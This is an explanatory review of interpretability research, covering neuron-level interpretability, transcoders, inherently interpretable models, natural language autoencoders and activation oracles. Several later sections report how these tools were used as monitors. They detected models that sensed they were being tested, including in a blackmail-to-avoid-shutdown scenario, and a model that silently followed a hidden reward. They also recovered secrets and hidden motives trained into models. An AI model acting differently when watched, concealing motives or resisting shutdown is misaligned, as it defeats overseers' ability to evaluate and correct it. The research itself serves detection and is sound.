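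### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated patterns.

Cammarata also reinterprets two old examples from InceptionV1. A Chinese news report by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes the methods. Researchers used to generate a synthetic image that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. These images often contained stray whiskers and fur, because the training data had so many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team kept the synthetic images closer to the way real images activate the network, and also looked at what made each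 neuron's activation most negative. They concluded that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to the pointed faces of foxes and to V-shaped jets of water from fireboats, while round shapes make its activation negative. The response to fireboats is good evidence for this interpretation, because a detector of cats and cars should not respond to them.

The other example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which information about cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They interpreted this as superposition and thought that later neurons recovered the car from the combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高, automated agents traced gradients through the circuit, ablated parts of it, and found that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera and pass their signal to circuits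 for both cars and dogs. This evidence comes from intervention, but it concerns one circuit in one old image network.

Under superposition, a network that runs short of neurons should combine unrelated things, whereas under recursive generalization each neuron should cover a broader category. Cammarata's team cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were still interpretable, according to 高, and one of them had replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Cammarata saw the same pattern in an improved InceptionV1 trained at sizes that differed by a factor of 300, where small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car and large versions had separate ones. These results count against superposition in image networks. But curves at different angles have an obvious broader category to merge into, so the results are weaker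 evidence about what happens when a network has to keep unrelated things apart.

A bigger difficulty is that people can find a connection between almost any two things. 高 illustrates recursive generalization with a neuron that first responds to rapeseed flowers, then also to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. If a chain that long counts as related, it is hard to say what would count as unrelated. Cammarata's best defence is that researchers can watch neurons grow during training and check that each new pattern appears next to an old one. Researchers could also show judges pairs of patterns, some from the same neuron and some from different neurons, and see whether they rate the same-neuron pairs as more closely related.

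### What the surveys counted

The headline numbers are far higher than the ones Cammarata cites from 2023:

| Network | Year | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer language model at Anthropic | 2023 | Median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability |
| Language model in an OpenAI project that Cammarata started | 2023 | About 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by the most generous measure |
| Improved InceptionV1, last layer | 2026 | 99 to 100% of neurons easily interpretable |
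| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | About 90% of neuron poles with one main job, 7% with two related jobs, 2 to 4% not yet understood |

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in many current language models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts the two poles separately. This is reasonable because the two signs have opposite effects on later layers. However, a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles.

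The models, the tools and the standard of judgement all changed between 2023 and 2026, so the table can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The InceptionV1 comparison is better controlled because Cammarata kept the size and training data the same and changed only the architecture, using improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. The 99 to 100% figure therefore applies only to the modified network. When Cammarata retrains the original design, its late layers are still messy, although even the least legible neurons there seem to have spread into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

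The Qwen figures come from preliminary audits and depend on several choices, including whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing and how far to look beyond a neuron's strongest activations. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. In small samples the team studied more closely, Cammarata puts the share of strong activations without arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. Cammarata doesn't think a single score matters much, but kept one in the essay because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

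The 90% figure would also be less impressive if random directions scored nearly as high under the same procedure, which is possible because annotators found patterns in most random directions in BERT.

### When a neuron fires and what it does

A perfect description of what makes a neuron fire may still not describe its role. An MLP neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by its current activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Its effect therefore depends on that vector and on what later layers do with the result, neither of which appears in the texts that activate the neuron.

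*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The inputs look unrelated, but the neuron's output is the same in both cases. Cammarata found a similar case in a neuron for the *Titanic*. The auditing tool listed unrelated functions for it and missed that it was often predicting "boat" as the next word, because the tool analysed only the preceding text.

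In both cases the firing description made the neuron look messier than it was. A firing description can also make a neuron look easier to understand than it is, because a neuron that fires on a single recognisable topic might have an effect that the topic doesn't reveal. The label "medical text" would fit both a neuron that helps a model give accurate doses and one that makes it add a disclaimer.

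Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic studied neurons' outputs directly by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and an output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This is better evidence for Cammarata's view than a survey of activating texts. However, the 1% figure only counts concepts contributed at the same time, and a neuron can still contribute different concepts in different contexts.

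*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but using them requires no labelled examples.

### Removing most of the neurons

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), provides more causal evidence. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. The team ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every pass through the model, and its prediction error on text rose by only 2.9%. Strong activations therefore matter more than weak ones in this model, which many other methods assume without testing. A small average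 increase could still hide serious damage to some rare ability.

Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

Research agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict when the neuron would fire. The judge was right 95% of the time, but it only had to distinguish activating passages from random text, and features from untrained networks also did well on tests of this kind. A harder test replaced a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions therefore capture much of the firing that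 the model depends on. But a description that never mentioned the neuron's effect could score just as well, because the simulation replaces only the activations and leaves the neuron's output vector unchanged.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied by repeating the ablation on 23 open models. Goodfire had left one part of its model untouched, an expert that processes every token. Counting this expert, the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons and not 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together would reduce the number it needed to 12%.

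Ordinary models without experts needed a larger share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed to keep the increase in error at 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation that covered every neuron the model needs for a single token would be far too long to read, even if each neuron had a perfect label. A narrower question, such as why the model chose "are" over "is", might involve far fewer neurons.

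The reply also suggests that the router accounts for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective mainly because the router had already grouped similar tokens. inneratom-ai had not checked whether this was also true of Goodfire's model. A study to test the 90% figure itself was still to come when the reply appeared on November 28.

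### Neurons against their replacements

If neurons are good units, researchers might not need transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoders with MLPs cut down to a few active neurons across several model families. Their simplest replacement for an MLP keeps only its strongest activations, about 50 for each token. In Gemma 3 4B, this approximated the MLP's output less accurately than using the output's average would have. After they trained a linear correction on the output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than they did with a transcoder. The pruned MLP still explained much less of the variance in the original MLP's output than the transcoder did, so some of what transcoders capture seems to make little difference to the model's behaviour.

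The comparison favours neurons somewhat, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to match the model's predictions, while ordinary transcoders learn only to copy the MLP's output. But they also calculated how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. In late layers, the pruned neurons matched this response at least as well as the transcoder did, even without the correction.

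They also found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. In most of the models, these features accounted for over half of all feature activity in late layers. They were also more stable across training runs. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with 32,000 features twice, about 7,600 of its 8,100 neuron-like features reappeared, compared with roughly 2,200 of the other 24,000. This may help explain why dictionaries from separate runs differ so much.

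At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but over their full range they had several distinct meanings and scored noticeably lower. They also missed specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. So even if every neuron had an accurate label, a concept as specific as a common phrase might not appear among the labels.

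Researchers were divided over the essay. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science, while Potts called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internals. That figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone can know what each part responds to and still know little about how millions of parts produce an answer together. Cammarata agrees that the role of combinations of neurons is an open question.

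### Training networks to be easier to read

Researchers can change how they train a model to make its parts easier to understand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes models in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. For simple behaviours, these models contained small, understandable circuits that were enough to produce the behaviour.

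*Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons can be active at once. In a detection test, GPT-4o mini's descriptions of 100 neurons predicted which passages would activate them with 86.6% accuracy, compared with about 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. This test also measures how well people or models can name what makes a neuron fire, so the earlier doubt about the neuron's role still applies.

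### Explanations that are part of the computation

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take a more direct approach. At the company Guide Labs, they first defined what would make an explanation faithful and then designed a model to meet the definition. Their explanations are attributions, which give each input word or concept a share of the responsibility for an output. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

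1. **Agreement:** it predicts how the output will change when someone intervenes. If $\Delta \ell$ is the actual change in a word's score and $\hat\Delta \ell$ is the change the attribution predicts, then $|\Delta \ell - \hat\Delta \ell| \le \xi$ for some chosen tolerance $\xi$.
2. **Validity:** the intervention puts the model in a kind of state that its training covered.

Many existing methods fail the second condition. To measure how much "keys" matters in "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher might replace the word's activation with zeros. An ordinary model has never processed such an input, so its output may have little to do with the word. Madsen and colleagues' model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked words, so masking "keys" gives it a familiar kind of input. When the researchers change concepts, they keep the changes within the range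 of values that the model normally produces or sees in training.

They call a whole model inherently interpretable only if it meets three more conditions. The concepts must be part of the computation that produces the output, their descriptions must be accurate, and together the concepts must account for at least a chosen share of each prediction.

The architecture meets the condition of agreement by simple addition. Between the main network and the final layer that scores each possible word, Madsen and colleagues placed a module that splits the activation into concepts and a remainder. The score of word $y$ is then

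$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts don't explain. Suppose "plural nouns" adds 2.0 to the score of "are", "furniture" adds 0.1 and the remainder adds 0.4, for a total of 2.5. Halving the contribution of "plural nouns" must then lower the score by exactly 1.0. No alignment map or replacement network is needed, because the model itself uses these numbers to choose the word.

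The training text had to be labelled with concepts before training began, so Madsen and colleagues built a system called Atlas. It extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and used these to label over a trillion tokens. Because the list of concepts is fixed, researchers can explain models from separate training runs in the same terms. This avoids the problem of choosing between rival dictionaries, but only by choosing the concepts in advance.

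### The cost, and what the guarantee covers

Madsen and colleagues trained diffusion models and ordinary models that predict the next word, with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of compute. The module caused a small loss of efficiency that did not change with scale. On their measures, larger models were also easier to interpret, predicting concepts more accurately and relying on them for more of the output.

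Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters, about 4% of them in the concept module. Its average benchmark score was within roughly 10% of those of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Some of that gap probably comes from the difference in training compute rather than from the interpretable design. The controlled comparison is better evidence that interpretability lowers performance only slightly, but it covers models far smaller than the leading ones.

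The exact guarantee covers only the last step, from concepts to words. It doesn't explain why the main network, which is still an ordinary large transformer, marked "plural nouns" as present. Andreas Madsen raised this objection to such designs in 2024, and he and his colleagues now say explicitly that they do not claim people can understand the entire model.

The labels are also less certain than the arithmetic. A concept labelled "sports" could carry hidden information about gender. Its number would still correctly predict the effect of changing the concept, but the label would be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues call this concept leakage, and adding up the contributions can't reveal it.

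The unlabeled remainder, $\rho(y)$, matters most to anyone looking for something unexpected. A model could satisfy the equation while sending nearly everything through the remainder, so the definition requires the concepts to cover a minimum share of each prediction. Even with high coverage, a dangerous tendency that matched none of the 33,000 concepts would have to pass through the remainder or through a concept whose label didn't mention it.

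## Descriptions of activations written by language models

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). Their method uses a language model to describe each activation in ordinary English, so the descriptions aren't limited to a fixed list of 33,000 concepts. The researchers report using it to examine new Claude models before release, partly to find things that don't appear in the models' answers. The descriptions are fluent and often sound right, so a plausible one is especially easy to mistake for a faithful one.

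### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with a placeholder where the vector belongs. Researchers put the activation there in place of a word's embedding, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads only these passages. It has the original model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, and a learned linear formula converts its final activation into an estimate of the original. Training reduces the average squared error:

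$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the verbalizer's text and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. This example omits the scaling. If the activation for "The keys to the cabinet" is (0.9, −0.2, 1.4, 0.1), the verbalizer writes "plural subject, verb expected next" and the reconstructor returns (0.8, −0.1, 1.4, 0.2), the squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.03.

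The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to a smaller reconstruction error more likely.

Unmodified copies of a model can't start this process because they have never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so they respond with nonsense. Researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's summary of these features from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This gives an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4, which joint training raises to 0.6 to 0.8. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's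 writing close to the style it learned in the warm start.

Claude writes these summaries without seeing any activations, so they are guesses about what a model might be tracking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

Nothing in the loss requires the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the explained variance kept rising. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of the problem. Let $\pi$ be a reversible relabelling of texts, such as swapping "singular" and "plural" wherever they occur. Replace every description $z$ by $\pi(z)$, and replace the reconstructor by one that first undoes the swap, $R'(z) = R(\pi^{-1}(z))$. Then

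$$R'(\pi(z)) = R(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))) = R(z)$$

Every reconstruction is the same as before, although the descriptions now call plural subjects singular. The argument is the same as for inserting $G$ and $G^{-1}$ between the layers of a linear network, so no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one kind of private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French, and the explained variance fell only slightly. The reconstructor therefore doesn't depend much on exact wording. But these changes preserve any false claims in the descriptions, so the test can't detect a verbalizer whose descriptions are consistently wrong.

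### Case studies that researchers could check

The main evidence for NLAs is a set of examples that researchers confirmed by other methods. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's description mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had started the next line.

To test whether the model was planning this rhyme, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

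$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

When the strength $\alpha$ was high enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, though, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This could have happened only because the edit made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often than with a random direction. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of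 the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn an edited description into a change that the model acts on. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer's descriptions are accurate. The description of the rhyme also quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that was not in the prompt, but the steering still worked.

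In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. Attribution graphs, which trace how features affect an output, supported this account. Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

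The most convincing example comes from early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model used it, and often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong confirmation because the faulty data exist whether or not the NLA's descriptions are right.

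### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

No such record exists for a model's beliefs, which are what safety researchers most want to read. Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in simulated situations, including one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. If the model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real situation. In one transcript of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail without mentioning a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

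To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random points in each response and asked a language model whether any of the descriptions showed awareness of a test. If at least one did, they counted the whole transcript as aware. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware of a test on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions. The figure for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai was below 1%.

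Since nobody can observe the model's suspicion directly, the researchers made three changes that should raise or lower it:

- They compared tests with real use. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. It was 4% for internal coding sessions (2 of 50, both of them conversations about designing tests).
- They added or subtracted a direction associated with awareness of a test. Adding it raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
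- They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the results don't show that this something is a belief. An activation that encoded how artificial a prompt sounds, or the format of a benchmark, would respond to the same changes in the same way. The steering direction has a similar problem. It came from comparing a prompt that announced a test with one that didn't, so it may add the topic of testing rather than the suspicion of being tested.

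Some of the recognition could also come from the verbalizer. The researchers counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness. But the verbalizer is a copy of Claude and has Claude's knowledge of popular benchmarks, so it might identify one from traces of the prompt in the activation even if the original model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbalizer could in principle infer more than an activation encodes. They think this is less likely than if it could read the whole conversation, since it receives only one activation at a time.

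The method also missed some awareness of being tested. On the blackmail test, the model mentioned being tested more often than the NLA detected this awareness, and even descriptions of activations right next to such a mention showed no sign of the awareness. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

### False statements about the visible text

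Researchers can check what an NLA says about the text that the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions for Opus 4.6 into separate claims and compare each with the text. How often the text supported a claim depended on how specific the claim was:

| Type of claim | Example, for a text about Korean history | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
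| Entity | The text mentions a figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were related to the text. For instance, one description named a Korean chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training while reconstruction improved.

Suppose a description says that a text mentions Jungjong and that the model suspects a test. A researcher can check the first claim by searching the text but has no source to check the second against. The same verbalizer wrote both claims, and its training rewarded neither for being true. Unless there is reason to think the verbalizer is more accurate about beliefs, its accuracy on claims that people can check is the best available guide to its accuracy on claims about the model's beliefs.

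The verbalizer could be right about the model's suspicion even when it invents details of the text, because by the later layers an activation may have lost the exact wording but still carry whatever the model is about to act on. A suspicion is closer to a theme than to a quotation. But a third of the claims about themes were unsupported too, and the warm start trained the verbalizer to imitate guesses about texts, with no verified examples of what a model believed. False claims about beliefs can also go unnoticed indefinitely, because people can't check them against the text as they can quotations.

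Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in themes, and in claims that recur at several points in a text, which were more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations have much in common and could lead the verbalizer to repeat the same mistake, which weakens recurrence as evidence. The researchers also found that deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

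Another approach is to reward true claims during training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this for the last 50 steps of training an NLA for Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims by comparing each description with the text and with several ways the model might continue it. Accuracy rose substantially, and the main drawback was that the NLA became worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Opus also couldn't check claims about the model's inner state, which matter most for safety. These claims neither raised nor lowered the reward, so the training doesn't directly make them more accurate.

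### Starting from false descriptions

If the loss doesn't require truth, the warm start may determine how truthful the descriptions are. Denamganaï cites an experiment that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using Anthropic's published code. The researchers changed only Claude's instructions for writing the summaries.

Their first change was to end every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to all its descriptions, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of that phase. They then had Claude write a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage. The descriptions have a length limit, so irrelevant words take space from those that help the reconstructor. This is good news for NLAs because a bias in the summaries won't necessarily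 survive training.

False summaries were a different matter. The researchers told Claude to write nonsense that was related to the text but wrong, and compared the resulting NLA with a normal one:

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Explained variance at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
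| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counts as plausible here if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it true of the text. The NLA that started from false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made its claims slightly more plausible and the normal NLA's claims much less plausible.

One likely explanation is that a small part of each description provides most of the information the reconstructor uses. Even when Claude made things up, it usually quoted the final word of the text correctly. The researchers trained another NLA only on the last paragraph of each summary, which describes that final word, and it reached an explained variance of 0.67. The false claims might also carry information if they vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn, as in the relabelling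 proof.

The experiment used one small and fairly old model, with a fifth of the documents Anthropic used for it. Even the normal NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so these percentages probably don't apply to larger models. The central result doesn't depend on the percentages, because one case is enough to show that descriptions can be almost entirely false even when reconstruction is good.

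More training doesn't reliably help either. Bazzani and Mossing tested their NLAs on several tasks during training. All the scores rose in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs became worse at revealing when a book was written and what technique the model had used to solve a maths problem.

### Telling a true account from a false one

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can pass a reconstruction test if it merely identifies the activation, as a licence plate identifies a car, because the reconstructor needs only enough information to tell which activation the verbalizer saw.

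Denamganaï measured the difference between identifying and describing. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and then several fluent rivals, each with one or two false claims. Another language model, acting as a monitor, had to rank the accounts using either the NLA's description or the transcript. If $s$ is the monitor's score and $s_0$ is its score with evidence from the wrong conversations, then

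$$\text{gain} = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

A monitor reading NLA descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations had a gain of 12%, equivalent to scoring 0.56 when mismatched evidence gave 0.5. For Gemma-3-12B, the gain was about 25%. With the transcript, the same monitor gained 92 to 100%. But monitors using the NLA for Qwen gained 58 to 74% when they only had to identify which conversation a description belonged to.

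This is a harsh test, because the rivals differed from the truth in specific claims, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already advise readers not to trust. The descriptions' failure in a second test is harder to excuse. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then ran them again without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors who read them learned little about its influence.

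### Asking questions about an activation

An NLA's user can't choose what it describes. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The prompt contains one placeholder for each activation, followed by the question. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

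$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The training set has about a million examples. Some are questions about instructions in a system prompt, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest, the oracle predicts the words before or after the activation. Training an oracle rewards correct answers, unlike training an NLA, but only to questions whose answers researchers already have.

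Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. A single question to the oracle recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the models' internals. The oracles were often wrong, and because they weren't trained to express uncertainty, they tended to answer even when they had little evidence.

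A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles and found that simple rewording of the questions changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points. When they asked why a model had given an answer about electronic locks, one oracle invented a story about memorable brand names. For this reason, they consider an unprompted description stronger evidence. An oracle could guess when asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian, but an NLA that mentions Russian has had no such cue.

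### Whose knowledge the descriptions contain

A correct answer might come from the activation, from the input text that the activation preserves, or from the language model that writes the answer. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tried to separate these sources. They studied two predecessors of today's tools: Patchscopes, which inserts activations into a model that hasn't been trained to interpret them, and a question-answering method whose training data was later reused to train activation oracles.

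One common benchmark consists of questions about simple facts, such as a country's currency. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trained method answered 64% correctly, and so did the same model when given only the input text and the question, without activations. High scores on this benchmark therefore don't show that a method reveals anything beyond the input.

Li and colleagues then trained a model on invented people with invented favourite foods, sports and so on. Only the model under study had learned these facts, and its input contained only a person's name. Neither method got any answers right. When only the model writing the answers had learned the facts, it gave the "correct" answers 12 to 50% of the time, although the activations came from a model that had never learned them. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses explain some of this. But the invented foods and sports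 can only have come from the model writing the answers.

The first arrangement may have failed completely partly because the activations didn't hold the facts in an accessible form. In a larger version of the experiment, even a linear probe was right only 18 to 38% of the time. Newer oracles have done somewhat better. Karvonen and colleagues gave models facts about made-up people that the models' oracles had never learned. The oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% for untrained oracles, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These results are modest, but they suggest that oracles can read some information that is in neither the input nor their own training.

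### What the descriptions add to a transcript

To judge whether NLA descriptions are useful in practice, we should compare them with what a reader can learn from the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer facts such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. It was usually more accurate reading NLA descriptions of its own activations than reading the original text, so the descriptions revealed information it seemed unable to report otherwise. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either source, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not have needed the NLA.

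*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on behaviour that nobody had implanted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 attempts that a short function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

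They collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Opus could read the transcript and, in some conditions, use an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE. None of the three improved its predictions. For Gemma, they changed Opus's AUROC by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every change was within the margin of error.

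The descriptions usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output stated the cause for only 0.6%. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do with a different prompt. The probe that detected the influence of hints is evidence against this, at least for that task and those models.

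Results are much better for models with implanted secrets. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word from most of the models they tested by describing how each model's activations differed from the original model's. NLAs also helped automated auditors find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues think these cases are easier because an implanted secret shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something already in the prompt, so a reader of the descriptions has no reason to single it out.

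Supporters of NLAs could reply that NLAs are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether language models could suggest the same hypotheses without an NLA, using four of Anthropic's case studies, including the rhyme, the rigged calculator and the switch to Russian. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for five possible explanations. In every case, the cause that the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made them easier to guess. Still, NLAs would be more valuable for generating hypotheses if they had led researchers to causes that a language model would be unlikely to guess.

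## Models' own accounts compared with their internals

An easier way to find out why a language model gave an answer is to ask it. If someone asks the model in the first example why it wrote "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", it may well answer that the subject is plural. This answer is a self-explanation, which the model produces one word at a time, like any other text. An internal explanation is one that researchers draw from the model's activations, weights or parts.

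Many models also write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. The model can draw on these steps as it produces its answer, so they may help cause the answer, which an explanation written afterwards can't do.

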